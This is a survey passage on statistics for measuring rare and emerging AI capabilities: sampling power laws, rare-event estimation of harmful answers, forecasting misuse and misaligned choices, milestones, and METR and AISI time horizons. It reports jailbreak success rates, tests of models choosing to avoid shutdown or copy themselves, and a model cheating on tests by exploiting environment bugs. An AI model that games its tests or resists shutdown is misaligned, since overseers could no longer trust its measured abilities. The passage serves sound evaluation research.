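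On a test with many items, the benefit of repeated attempts depends on how success rates vary across the items. The two hypothetical tests below have the same single-attempt score. In one, every item has a success rate of 2.8%. In the other, equal numbers of items have rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

| Attempts per item | Solved, all items at 2.8% | Solved, mixed items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
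| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this effect to explain a puzzle. Two earlier studies, one of models solving problems and one of people jailbreaking models (getting past their safety training), had found that the average success rate improved slowly with the number of attempts, following

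$$-\log(\text{average success rate}) \approx a k^{-b}.$$

But on a single item, the same quantity should fall exponentially, roughly as $(1-p)^k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reanalysed the data, which covered 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts, and found that it did. The average fell more slowly because a small share of items had extremely low success rates. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ only if the density of single-attempt success rates near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of very hard prompts, since attackers succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

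They also propose a way to forecast the curve using the zeros. With 1,000 attempts per item, a tester can't tell a success rate of $10^{-4}$ from one of $10^{-6}$, but does know how many items had no successes. The method fits a distribution of success rates that puts the right share of items in that unmeasurable range. On synthetic data, it estimated $b$ with about a tenth of the relative error of a line fitted directly to the averages.

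That improvement depends on assuming a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution. An item the model could solve once in a million attempts and one it could never solve both score zero. If a fifth of the items are impossible for the model, the average will level off at 80% as attempts increase, and a smooth distribution fitted to the zeros will not predict this.

### Estimating rates too small to sample

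Repeated sampling has uncovered behaviour that a single attempt misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

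An automatic grader judged these answers, and at this scale even rare grading errors matter. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests as answered harmfully even if every answer were harmless. The grader's error rate therefore limits how low a rate testers can reliably measure.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behavior that need less. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two approaches on a simplified case, estimating the probability that a random input makes a small model produce one particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they knew from running about four billion samples, and allowed each approach only 65,536 runs of the model.

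*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distorted distribution $q$ in which the event is common, then corrects for the distortion:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right].$$

If the distortion makes an input 1,000 times more common, each success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. *Activation extrapolation* needs no successes. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activity or outputs on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of the distribution's tail would produce the token.

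Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted them using the true probabilities before comparing methods, which a tester in the field could not do. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same benchmark without that adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens because none of the sampled inputs produced them, while the better of the two extrapolation methods tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which approaches the rare event through a series of easier thresholds, was less biased, but it scored worse than that extrapolation method when they penalised underestimates heavily. Such a penalty seems reasonable for a warning system, since hiding a danger is worse than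 raising a false alarm.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They made a model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activity, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. But rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

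The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model gives too little probability to some harmful answers, those answers carry very large weights. The estimate is then too low when the sample misses them and can be far too high when the sample happens to include one.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model's outputs with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often various blends comply, then extend the trend to the original model. They tested this on prompts where Qwen 3 4B had never complied in 100 attempts. The method could identify which prompts would get the model to comply at least once in 100,000 attempts, and it did so as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. The trend was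 nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

Most of these experiments on whole answers measure whether a model will do something that its training discourages. Testers can weaken that training to get a second model that does it often, but they can't make such a model for an ability that no model yet has to any useful degree. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They periodically shift their sampling towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activity. This method might suit weak abilities better, provided that the internal signal tracks progress on the task.

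### Forecasting the riskiest query

A model may receive billions of queries after release, so even a large test will miss some kinds of query that produce harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how bad the worst of these queries will be. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a random answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A query that gets a refusal nearly every time might still have an elicitation probability of 0.001. This gives the tester a graded score for each query even when every answer so far has been harmless.

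Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. It indicates roughly how risky the worst of $n$ queries will be. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries scoring above $\psi$, written $S(\psi)$, follows a straight line at the high end:

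$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, set $S = 1/n$, and solve for the score that one query in $n$ should reach:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

In terms of the original probabilities, $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and under the power law it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in $n$. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

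Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of three quantities: the highest elicitation probability of any query, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, and the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. The third quantity is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. This extends the repeated-attempts formula to queries with different probabilities.

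For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all settings, the forecast was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. These errors were small in absolute terms, below 0.02 on average, because most of the probabilities were tiny. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

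The researchers also tested multiple-choice questions on which a model could choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, varying the instructions that set up the model's role. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But many of those cases needed no forecast, because the behaviour had already appeared in the test. On questions where the misaligned choice had never reached a probability of 0.5, the forecasts had a much smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18.

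Ten scores are not many to fit a line to, and the results vary with which queries are in the test. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and far smaller than the billions of queries a popular model receives. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast can fail even when both sets come from the same source. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. The forecast relies on the straight line continuing beyond the test, and on the test containing the riskiest kinds of query. If one prompt in a hundred million is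 dangerous, a deployment of ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred dangerous ones, but a test of a million will almost certainly contain none, and a line fitted to the other scores cannot reveal them. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the line.

The horizontal axis in this work is the number of queries to a single model, whereas a capability curve compares different models. The fitted $a$ and $b$ describe only the model under test, and Jones and colleagues give no rule for how these values change in its successor. A tester could use the method to replace zeros with estimates for several models, but would need another way to forecast the result for the next model.

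## Graded scores for long tasks: steps completed and time horizons

When a model fails every attempt at a long task, a tester can learn more from the same attempts by giving partial credit. The usual way is to divide the task into *milestones*, intermediate results that someone can check, and count how many the model reaches. If a model fails a ten-milestone task ten times, its completion rate is zero, but the milestone count shows whether it usually stopped at the second milestone or the ninth.

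METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argued that tests should measure dangerous capabilities on a continuous, evenly spaced scale instead of against a single threshold. Developers could then fit scaling laws to the scores, forecast them, and express their safety margin in the same units. Milestone counts are fairly continuous but rarely evenly spaced, because the steps of a real task differ in difficulty. A gain of six steps may therefore reflect a small improvement or a large one, depending on which six.

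Milestones also show where a model gets stuck, but if the steps must be done in a fixed order, they don't measure how well it would do on the later ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had this problem with Cooling Tower, a simulated exercise focused on industrial control systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did not finish it in AISI's first tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure to finish didn't necessarily mean that it was bad at the industrial part.

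### One exercise, two scores

Another AISI exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the exercise in ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

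Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, which could already get halfway through the task. Opus 4.6's completion rate was still zero, so by that score alone the ability seems to appear with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6's average number of steps was the useful score for warning, because it was already well above zero.

The later rise from 16 to 22 steps gave no extra warning, since it came mostly from the completions themselves. The three complete attempts account for 96 of the 220 steps across all ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. If the three had also stopped at 18, the average would have risen by about two steps instead of six.

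Ten attempts are also too few to measure a completion rate well. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same true completion rate and three of their twenty combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about 10% of the time. Similarly, if the two Mythos checkpoints had the same true rate, the second would beat the first by at least as much as it did about 18% of the time. AISI's other results make it likely that both improvements are real, but the completion counts alone don't establish it.

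Both scores also depend on how long the model is allowed to keep working. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. A higher limit would probably have raised its average and its completion rate.

### What an average can hide

An average of 16 steps out of 32 is compatible with very different completion rates. If every attempt stops after step 16, the completion rate is zero. If half the attempts fail at the first step and the other half go all the way, it is 50%. More generally, if a model completes $m$ of $n$ steps on average, its completion rate $c$ can lie anywhere in the range

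$$\max(0,\; m-n+1) \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{m}{n}.$$

The lower limit stays at zero until the average exceeds $n-1$. A model could average 31 steps out of 32 and never finish the task if it always failed at the last step.

A single hard step, or bottleneck, has the same effect when testers score each step separately. For example, a model might succeed 99% of the time on nine steps of a ten-step task and 1% of the time on the tenth. Its average success rate per step is 89%. If every step had that success rate, the model would complete the task 32% of the time. Its actual completion rate is $0.99^9 \times 0.01$, or about 0.9%.

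Averages can also make one generation of models look like a bigger advance than the next when it was actually a smaller one. The table compares three hypothetical models on this task.

| Model | Nine ordinary steps | Hard step | Average per step | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 81% | 0.4% |
| B | 99% | 1% | 89% | 0.9% |
| C | 99% | 50% | 94% | 46% |

The average rises by eight points from A to B and five points from B to C. A developer plotting it would see progress slow just as the model became able to do the task. The product of the step rates or a separate curve for the hard step would show the change. A tester who wants a single per-step figure could use the geometric mean, which is 63% for model B. Raising 63% to the tenth power does give its completion rate of about 0.9%.

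When an attempt ends at the first failure, the score also depends on where the hard step comes. Model B would complete 8.6 steps on average if the hard step came last but only 0.1 if it came first, even though its completion rate would be the same.

AISI's results may contain a bottleneck of this kind. If all 32 steps were equally reliable and the first failure ended an attempt, an average of 16 steps would imply a completion rate of about 22%, and an average of 22 steps would imply about 46%. AISI observed completion rates of 0% and 30%. A few unusually hard steps in the second half would explain the lower rates, but chance could too. A model with a true completion rate of 22% would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

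### Estimating the completion rate from milestones

Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Mary Phuong proposed in 2024 to use milestones for estimating completion rates too low to observe. In their *milestone method*, testers start the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it reaches the next milestone. They then multiply the results:

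$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i),$$

where $M_i$ means that the model has reached milestone $i$.

Starting from prepared states lets testers observe the later stages even if the model always gets stuck early, which avoids the problem AISI had with Cooling Tower. It also makes estimates less noisy. Suppose a task has three milestones, each with a 10% success rate, so the true completion rate is 0.1%. A tester who makes 100 attempts at the whole task will record no successes about 90% of the time. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the typical error in the estimated completion rate is about half the true rate. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that dividing a task into necessary milestones cannot increase the variance of the estimate.

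The method can produce very low upper bounds from few attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the DeepMind team's result for the four-milestone task "Implement paper". Two versions of Gemini 1.0 failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. The team reported that the probability of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700.

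The bound of 1 in 2,700 is the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% Bayesian credible interval. The DeepMind team treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at each milestone, then updated on the ten failures there. After the update, the rate at any one milestone could still be as high as 28%, but all four rates are unlikely to be that high together, so the upper limit on their product is far lower than 28%. The team reached this bound with 40 attempts at parts of the task, whereas a tester who attempted only the whole task would need about 10,000 straight failures to reach it.

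That saving depends on the milestones being independent of one another. Multiplying their success rates, like using the formula for equal steps, gives too low a result when some attempts are harder than others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a hidden factor makes every attempt in a series succeed or every attempt fail. If the factor is favourable 10% of the time, multiplying the success rates of two milestones gives 1%, but the true rate of reaching both is 10%. The hidden factor might be whether the model has understood the instructions.

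The method also assumes that a model can succeed only by passing the chosen milestones in the chosen order. Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten programming, logic and mathematics tasks, selected because each stage depended on the one before. They ran 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 at each milestone, mostly with GPT-4o. When they counted a whole attempt as successful only if every intermediate answer was right and in order, the milestone estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. The estimates were consistently too low when they graded only the final answer, which is usually what matters in practice, and for seven tasks the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval.

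The models were finding routes that the milestones did not allow for, so counting milestones can underestimate what they can do. This problem is likely to be worse on open-ended tasks, such as fixing several bugs that a programmer could tackle in any order. For a warning system, underestimating a capability is worse than overestimating it.

The DeepMind team's second method, *expert best-of-N*, is for stages that a model never passes. At each step the model proposes several continuations, and a human expert reads them from most to least probable and picks the first that looks promising. Picking the continuation in position $i$ multiplies the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even picking the top one halves the estimate, so a model that needed no help, because its first suggestion was right at all ten steps of a task, would still get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues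 found that these estimates were too low and correlated little with true success rates.

### Bounds for repeated attempts

The 1-in-2,700 bound applies to one trial, but a model or its user may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what a record of only failures implies for a series of attempts. They count each try at a single milestone as one attempt, and show that the result depends heavily on the consequences of a failure.

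If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs an unbroken run of successes. With $k$ milestones that each have a small success rate $p$, the probability of finishing within $B$ attempts is then about

$$Bp^k.$$

If the model keeps its progress after a failure, as it could by saving its work, the probability is about

$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!},$$

as long as $Bp$ is small. In the first case the risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts. In the second it grows with the $k$-th power of that number.

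For the record of ten failures at each of four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts the model can make while its risk of completing the task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If failures erase all progress, the limit is 169 attempts by their formula and 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the model keeps its progress, the limit is 10.

To see why these numbers differ so much, suppose that each milestone has a success rate of 8.8%. A model with this ability would fail all forty tests 2.5% of the time, so forty failures don't rule out that success rate. Given 100 attempts, the model would have less than a 0.6% chance of completing the task if every failure sent it back to the start, but about a 98% chance if it kept its progress.

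More testing helps much less when the model can save progress. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, testers would need about 1,200 straight failures if every failure erased all progress, but about 16 million if the model kept its progress.

These bounds also rely on two conditions that the tests cannot check. The model must have no alternative route, and its chance of passing a milestone in real use, whatever has happened before, must never be higher than its chance when starting from the prepared state. Højmark and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the first condition. A model that learns from its failures would violate the second.

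### Time horizons

Milestones measure how far a model gets through one task. A *time horizon* instead summarises its results on many tasks of different lengths, each of which it passes or fails. METR introduced the measure in 2025 and defines length as the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

- METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates.
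- It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
- It fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success rate from task length.
- It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the regression uses the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

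$$P(\text{success}\mid t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the task length, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, so the gap between the two horizons depends only on $\beta$.

A time horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take people, not by how long the model works. When models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, so a person who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task sooner.

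METR's results for two models show how much the choice between the 50% and 80% horizons can matter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running post on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A few months later, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite and measured 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon had more than doubled, while the 80% horizon had barely changed.

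Each pair of figures determines a curve, with $\beta$ about 0.82 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. The curves predict these success rates:

| Task length | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

Opus 4.5's advantage was on long tasks, and the 80% horizon mostly reflects performance on short ones. Which horizon gives better warning depends on the harm. If one success after many failures is enough to cause damage, the 80% horizon could stay low even after a model has become dangerous. Over the whole series of models, though, METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

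METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Such a figure would be fragile, since extending the two curves to 99% gives about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 7 seconds for Opus 4.5, the reverse of their order at 50% and 80%.

The gap between the horizons is also wider than the formula for equal steps predicts. If longer tasks differed only in having more of these steps, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon for every model. It was 5.5 times as long for GPT-5 and nearly 11 times as long for Opus 4.5. Tasks of the same length evidently differ greatly in how hard they are for a model.

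A 50% time horizon of about two hours doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing each two-hour task. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the task suite changes the curve

A model's estimated horizon can change when the task suite changes. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported results from an enlarged suite. The 50% estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

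METR then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the data file behind METR's tracker in October 2026 listed Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. That interval contains all the estimates METR had given for this model.

Time horizon estimates become much less certain when a model can do nearly every task in the suite. Fitting a logistic curve requires some failures to locate where success falls off, and without them any sufficiently long horizon fits the data. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

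*OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

AISI has the same problem with the shorter cybersecurity tasks it uses to calculate 80% horizons. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend, partly because its longest task takes only 12 hours and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt.

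A perfect score on six tasks, like a score of zero, is consistent with a wide range of true success rates. If the six were a random sample of long tasks, a model that could do only 61% of such tasks would pass all six 5% of the time.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. It understates recent models most, since they gain more from extra tokens, so it can flatten the curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress.

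### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

The result of METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, depended mainly on how testers scored cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

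| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

Each way of scoring a cheating run assumes something different about what the model could have done honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes the model would not have solved the task by permitted means, which may be too pessimistic. Counting it as a success treats finding a shortcut as the same as doing the work. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

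METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. At this level of ability, the time horizon was no longer enough to determine whether the model was significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR judged that it was not, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared.

### Tasks that need judgement

Even a precise horizon applies only to tasks like those in the suite. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too artificial to support conclusions about real work, and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. He also points to several limitations that METR itself had listed, including that very few tasks penalize mistakes, which matters for harms in which one error could expose the attempt.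 AISI's simulated networks similarly have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off a security alert.

METR acknowledges that time horizons vary greatly between fields and expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. But the trend in other fields was similarly exponential, so the horizon may be a better guide to how fast models are improving than to how capable they are.

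By September 2026, METR was relying on a few demanding tasks for at least some evaluations. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five such tasks before its release, including a dataset of conceptual arguments and a constrained competition to speed up the training of a small language model.

In November METR published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical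 arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

That last result is again a pass/fail score with no successes, so it doesn't show how close the designs came to being useful. METR's staff could find out by rating the parts of each design separately, though they would then have to decide how much credit to give a design with a good question but a bad scoring rule.

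## Real shifts that a smooth score can hide

Partial credit can replace an apparent jump with a gradual curve, but averaging can also flatten a change that really was sudden. Suppose a test weights 100 skills equally, and a developer's models acquire each skill all at once, each at a different model size. The mean score then rises one percentage point at a time. If only one skill matters for the harm in question, the score on that skill goes from 0 to 1 while the mean score goes from, say, 0.56 to 0.57.

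Switching from accuracy to a graded score wouldn't reveal the change, because averaging across skills hides it. Averaging the loss over a large body of text, or the results of several training runs, can also hide a change.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of language models on this effect. They assume that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, or *quanta*, each of which the network has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm. Larger models learn more quanta, starting with those that reduce the loss most. The share of tokens that call for the $k$-th quantum follows a power law,

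$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is positive and dividing by $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. If learning a quantum cuts the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the tokens that need it, a model with the first $n$ quanta has an average loss of about

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

A model learns each quantum all at once, but its average loss falls smoothly. If all quanta take up the same number of parameters, the number learned, $n$, grows in proportion to model size, so the loss follows the familiar power law in size.

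The argument that pass/fail scoring creates jumps relies on that same power law and on the assumption that the probability of a correct token on a particular task rises just as smoothly. The quantization model shows that this doesn't follow, because the average over all text can be smooth even if every single task changes suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network received a string of 100 bits and had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones, with a different trio for each subtask. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4, so about 35% of the examples belonged to the most common subtask and roughly one in 17,000 to the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different points in training, and the average loss fell smoothly.

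This shows that the mechanism can work on data built to suit it. The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for the Pythia models, a public family with up to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta at once. That may be right, but we would also expect gradual improvement if skills did not come in discrete pieces, so we can't tell from these curves which explanation is correct.

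*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports part of the theory by deriving a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions about data. But its model suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time. If so, the average hides fewer sudden gains than the 100-skill example implies.

### Rare skills and the total loss

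How much a skill lowers the average loss over all text depends on the share of tokens that require it and how much it lowers the loss on each. If one token in 100,000 requires a skill, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 8 bits to 1, the average falls by 0.00007 bits. A tiny improvement in predicting punctuation could easily lower the average by more.

In the Pythia models, most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. Losses close to zero were by far the most frequent but contributed little. The tokens that require a rare skill may well be among the harder ones, but the skill can still be invisible in the mean because so few tokens need it.

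A skill that helps with a lot of ordinary text is easier to see in the loss. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that *induction heads* form in a discrete transition during training. An induction head is a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Text often repeats names and phrases, so this helps in many places. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) counts such mechanisms for learning from context among the breakthroughs that appeared as sudden drops in the loss.

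The other classic case is grokking, which Power and colleagues described the same year. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. The networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly but scored at chance on new ones until much later, when their accuracy on new examples suddenly rose. The training loss gave no warning because it was already close to zero. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes later work in which internal circuits formed gradually while accuracy was flat, so the sudden rise may be only the last stage of a slower change.

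Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that breakthroughs are common and that the average loss conceals most of them because they happen at different times. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped its individual predictions by the shape of their loss curves. This sorted the predictions by digit position. To find skills that overlap within a single prediction, they also split each change in loss by direction in the space of the model's parameters. In its simplest form, the change between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model) is

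$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b g_b(x)\, d_b,$$

where $\Delta L(x)$ is the change in loss on one example $x$, $g_b(x)$ is how steeply that loss slopes in direction $b$, and $d_b$ is how far training moved the model in that direction. Grouping the resulting curves also picked out the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary loss curves had not revealed.

Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. This is a weakness because every curve has such a point, even one that rises steadily with a little noise, so the date alone doesn't show that anything sudden happened. The evidence for a breakthrough is that the groups make sense, as the carrying group does.

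*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives an example of how the timing of improvements can shape a loss curve. In an ordinary version of BERT, an early language model from Google, prediction from short and long stretches of context seemed to improve all at once, and the loss dropped steeply. The researchers then trained a version while suppressing an attention pattern associated with syntax. The improvements came one after another, starting with the longest stretches, and the loss fell gradually. The researchers caution that the improvements in the ordinary version may only look simultaneous, because they saved fewer checkpoints at that stage.

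### A tipping point in training loss

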